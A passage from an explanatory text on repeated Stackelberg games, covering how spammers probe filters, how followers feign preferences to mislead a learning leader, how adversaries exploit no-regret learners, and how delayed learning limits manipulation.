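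The same trade-off applies to spam if the operator can learn from the attack, though the figure of 1/4 doesn't carry over directly because a spammer's game isn't zero-sum. If a spammer uses a gap in the filter for a huge campaign, users report the messages and the operator closes the gap. Likewise, an operator who has found a reliable sign of a certain spammer can block all of that spammer's mail at once, but the spammer will then know that something gave them away.

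### Probing the filter

The attacker in the example already had its secret, but a spammer usually has to discover what a filter misses, which it can do by sending messages and noting which ones get through. In 2005, Lowd and Meek analysed how many such tests an adversary needs to find a disguise that works without changing the message much. This may take far fewer tests than reconstructing the whole classifier.

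A myopic sender never probes if a test costs more than it earns in the same round. A patient sender also counts the later benefits. Suppose a test costs *c* and has a probability *q* of revealing a gap worth *g* per round. The sender can use the gap from the next round on, and after each round it stays open with probability *s*. Probing then pays if

q · g · δ/(1 − δs) > c.

With c = 1, q = 0.1, g = 2 and δ = 0.95, the left side is about 1.31 if gaps stay open with probability 0.9, so the sender probes. If the probability is 0.5, the left side is about 0.36, and the sender does not probe. An operator can therefore discourage probing by retraining quickly, even if the filter has just as many gaps.

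In a static game with complete information, there is nothing to probe for, because the sender can work out the equilibrium in advance.

### Pretending to want something else

Learning from an opponent's behaviour is also risky, because the opponent may know that someone is learning from it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a ranger who protects two conservation areas. The ranger can patrol only one area at a time and commits to a probability of patrolling each. A poacher sees the probabilities and picks an area. The poacher is type A or type B, depending on current black-market prices, and the ranger considers both types equally likely.

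| Patrol | Attack | Ranger's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger's best commitment is to patrol area 1 with probability 3/4. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. Gan and colleagues assume that the poacher breaks the tie in the ranger's favour and attacks area 1, which gives the ranger 1/2. Against type B, the best commitment is to patrol each area with probability 1/2, and the ranger gets 0.

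A ranger who doesn't know the poacher's type could try different patrols and observe the responses. But a type A poacher can respond exactly as type B would. The ranger then settles on equal patrols, and the poacher attacks area 1 for a payoff of −½ + ½ × 3 = 1 instead of 0. The ranger gets 0 against both types, whereas honest responses would have given an average of ¼.

The ranger can prevent this by committing in advance to a policy, a rule for how it will use what it learns. If the poacher behaves like type B, the ranger patrols area 1 slightly more than half the time, which makes type B prefer area 2. To keep imitating type B, a type A poacher must then attack area 2, which gives it about −1/3, so it does better to be honest. The ranger gets about 0.005 less against type B and averages 0.2475.

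Gan and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find or even closely approximate the best such policy in every game. The problem can be solved efficiently if the leader can randomise over commitments and requires that honesty be the follower's best option.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, show that a follower who can feign any preferences can efficiently compute which ones are best to feign. A follower who fully controls what the leader learns can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader could guarantee with no information about the follower. To do so, the follower pretends that it would respond to every other commitment in the way that is worst for the leader.

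In the poaching example, the ranger gets 0 against the deceptive poacher, barely more than the maximin payoff of about −0.0025 that it could have guaranteed without learning anything. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) find in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that this is the normal result of manipulation in security games. The defender learns a maximin strategy, which it could have computed without observing the attacker.

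The same can happen in a prediction game. Suppose the learner in the one-email game infers the sender's transformation cost from the sender's responses and then makes the best commitment. If the sender always behaves as though its transformation cost were half the true value, it will disguise the email more heavily.

| Sender's behaviour | w | ẋ | Learner's cost | Sender's true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
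| Honest | 0.290 | 0.837 | 0.621 | 0.835 |
| Feigns cheap changes | 0.227 | 0.754 | 0.637 | 0.813 |

The heavier disguise inconveniences the sender, but it leads the learner to put less weight on the feature, which leaves the sender better off overall. An operator who estimates the missing cost parameter by watching senders could therefore arrive at the value that a patient sender wants the operator to use.

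Deception can also help both sides. In the bulk-mail game, suppose the operator must commit to one of the two filters, and the sender acts as though flooding a lenient filter were worth 2 to it instead of 5. The operator then commits to the lenient filter, the sender shows restraint to keep up the act, and both get 3 instead of 1. Gan and colleagues make the same point with a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

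### Exploiting a no-regret learner

An operator might use a no-regret algorithm instead of estimating the sender's preferences. But external regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so an opponent who plans those moves across rounds may still be able to exploit an algorithm with low regret.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, an adversary who plans against a no-regret learner can always get close to its Stackelberg payoff per round, the payoff it would get by committing first. Without any announcement, the adversary makes the learner the follower by playing its best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Any other response lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one only in a vanishing share of rounds.

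In three cases, the adversary can't get substantially more than this:

- The game is zero-sum, or the two payoffs always add up to the same constant.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner's algorithm has no swap regret. This means that it would not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another, for any combination of such replacements.

Many common algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, lack this third guarantee. They are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. The next game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, shows how an adversary can exploit this. The learner's payoff comes first.

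| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversary: campaign 1** | 0.01, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| **Adversary: campaign 2** | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The adversary's Stackelberg payoff is 0. The adversary wants the learner to use filter C against campaign 2, but if it commits to campaign 2 more than half the time, the learner's best response is filter B.

Suppose the adversary runs campaign 1 for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and campaign 2 for the rest. The learner uses filter A in the first half because it has the best record. By round 500, the totals are 5 for filter A, 0 for filter C and −500 for filter B. When campaign 2 begins, filter A loses its lead within about five rounds. Filter B is now the right choice, but it needs the entire second half to make up for its bad record, so the learner uses filter C almost until the end and the adversary gets 2 per round. If the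 learner follows past totals closely, the adversary averages about 0.99 per round over the whole series.

The learner's regret is still close to zero, because no single filter would have earned much more than 0 over all 1,000 rounds. But its swap regret is large, because replacing filter C with filter B would have gained 1 in nearly every round of the second half. An operator who gives old mail less weight would recover sooner from this plan, but a different plan might exploit the shorter memory.

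### Planning the best exploitation is hard

A simple two-stage plan was enough in that game, but finding the best plan can be much harder. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best plan's against a learner using multiplicative weights. The adversary in this result knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule.

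In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners (*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*). Their result holds even if the adversary may randomise in every round but the plan it has to match may not. They prove this by building games in which a profitable plan reveals a large set of points in a network, no two of which are directly linked. Finding such a set is already known to be hard.

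This hardness gives an operator limited protection, because it applies to specially constructed games and an adversary can do serious damage without the best plan. Lack of information may be a bigger obstacle for the adversary. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis report that Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli earlier found games in which an adversary who doesn't know the learner's payoffs needs exponentially many rounds to discover its best commitment against some mean-based learners. A polynomial number is enough against learners with no swap regret. A learner with a long memory responds to the whole history, so the adversary may have to repeat a new move many times before the learner reacts.

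Planning across rounds is easier in zero-sum games, but there is less to gain from it. The adversary can choose the best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Its total will then fall short of the best plan's total by no more than the learner's regret bound, which becomes negligible when averaged over many rounds.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, give the example of a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper who follows a known learning rule. The kicker can't keep a fixed advantage per kick, but can still gain from the goalkeeper's adjustments. With a common choice of learning rate and suitable conditions on the goalkeeper's response, the kicker's total gain over T kicks is at least of order √T, even if the goalkeeper's records contain random errors. Ignoring constants, that is 100 over 10,000 kicks, or 0.01 per kick.

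### Learning slowly on purpose

An agent who misleads a learner gives up some reward now and benefits only when the learner reacts. If the learner reacts later, an impatient agent has less reason to mislead it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a general method for a leader who learns from a patient follower, in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*.

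Suppose the leader uses each response only after D rounds, and the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A misleading response today can't affect anything before then. Everything the follower could gain from that point on is worth at most

δ^D + δ^(D+1) + … = δ^D/(1 − δ).

The follower will never sacrifice more than this amount in the current round, so its responses are nearly honest. The formula gives a delay of 70 rounds to keep the sacrifice below 0.01 when δ = 0.9, and about 920 rounds when δ = 0.99.

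The leader still needs a learning method that tolerates small errors, because a nearly honest response can differ from a true best response. The method must also work with delayed feedback. One option is to run D copies of an algorithm in turn, so that each copy gets its feedback before it acts again, but this can multiply the regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues often do better by collecting responses in batches and updating after each batch.

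For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues have a regret bound that grows like T^(3/4), the same rate that Dong and colleagues obtained when every sender is strategic but myopic. The follower's patience multiplies the bound by the fourth root of 1/(1 − δ), which is about 1.8 for δ = 0.9 and 3.2 for δ = 0.99. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The leader must know δ to choose the delay, although Haghtalab and colleagues also have versions for security games and pricing that don't require knowing δ.

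In spam filtering, the delay could be impractically long. If a round lasts a day and δ is 0.9, the operator would have to wait 70 days before using what it learned. Shortening the rounds doesn't solve this, because a sender who cares as much about next week as before will discount less from one round to the next.

Delay also makes probing more attractive, since any gap the sender finds stays open longer. An operator has reason to update slowly if it expects senders to feign preferences, and quickly if it mainly fears probing. Deliberate delay therefore suits a lender that adjusts its credit rules a few times a year better than a filter that has to stop a new campaign within hours.
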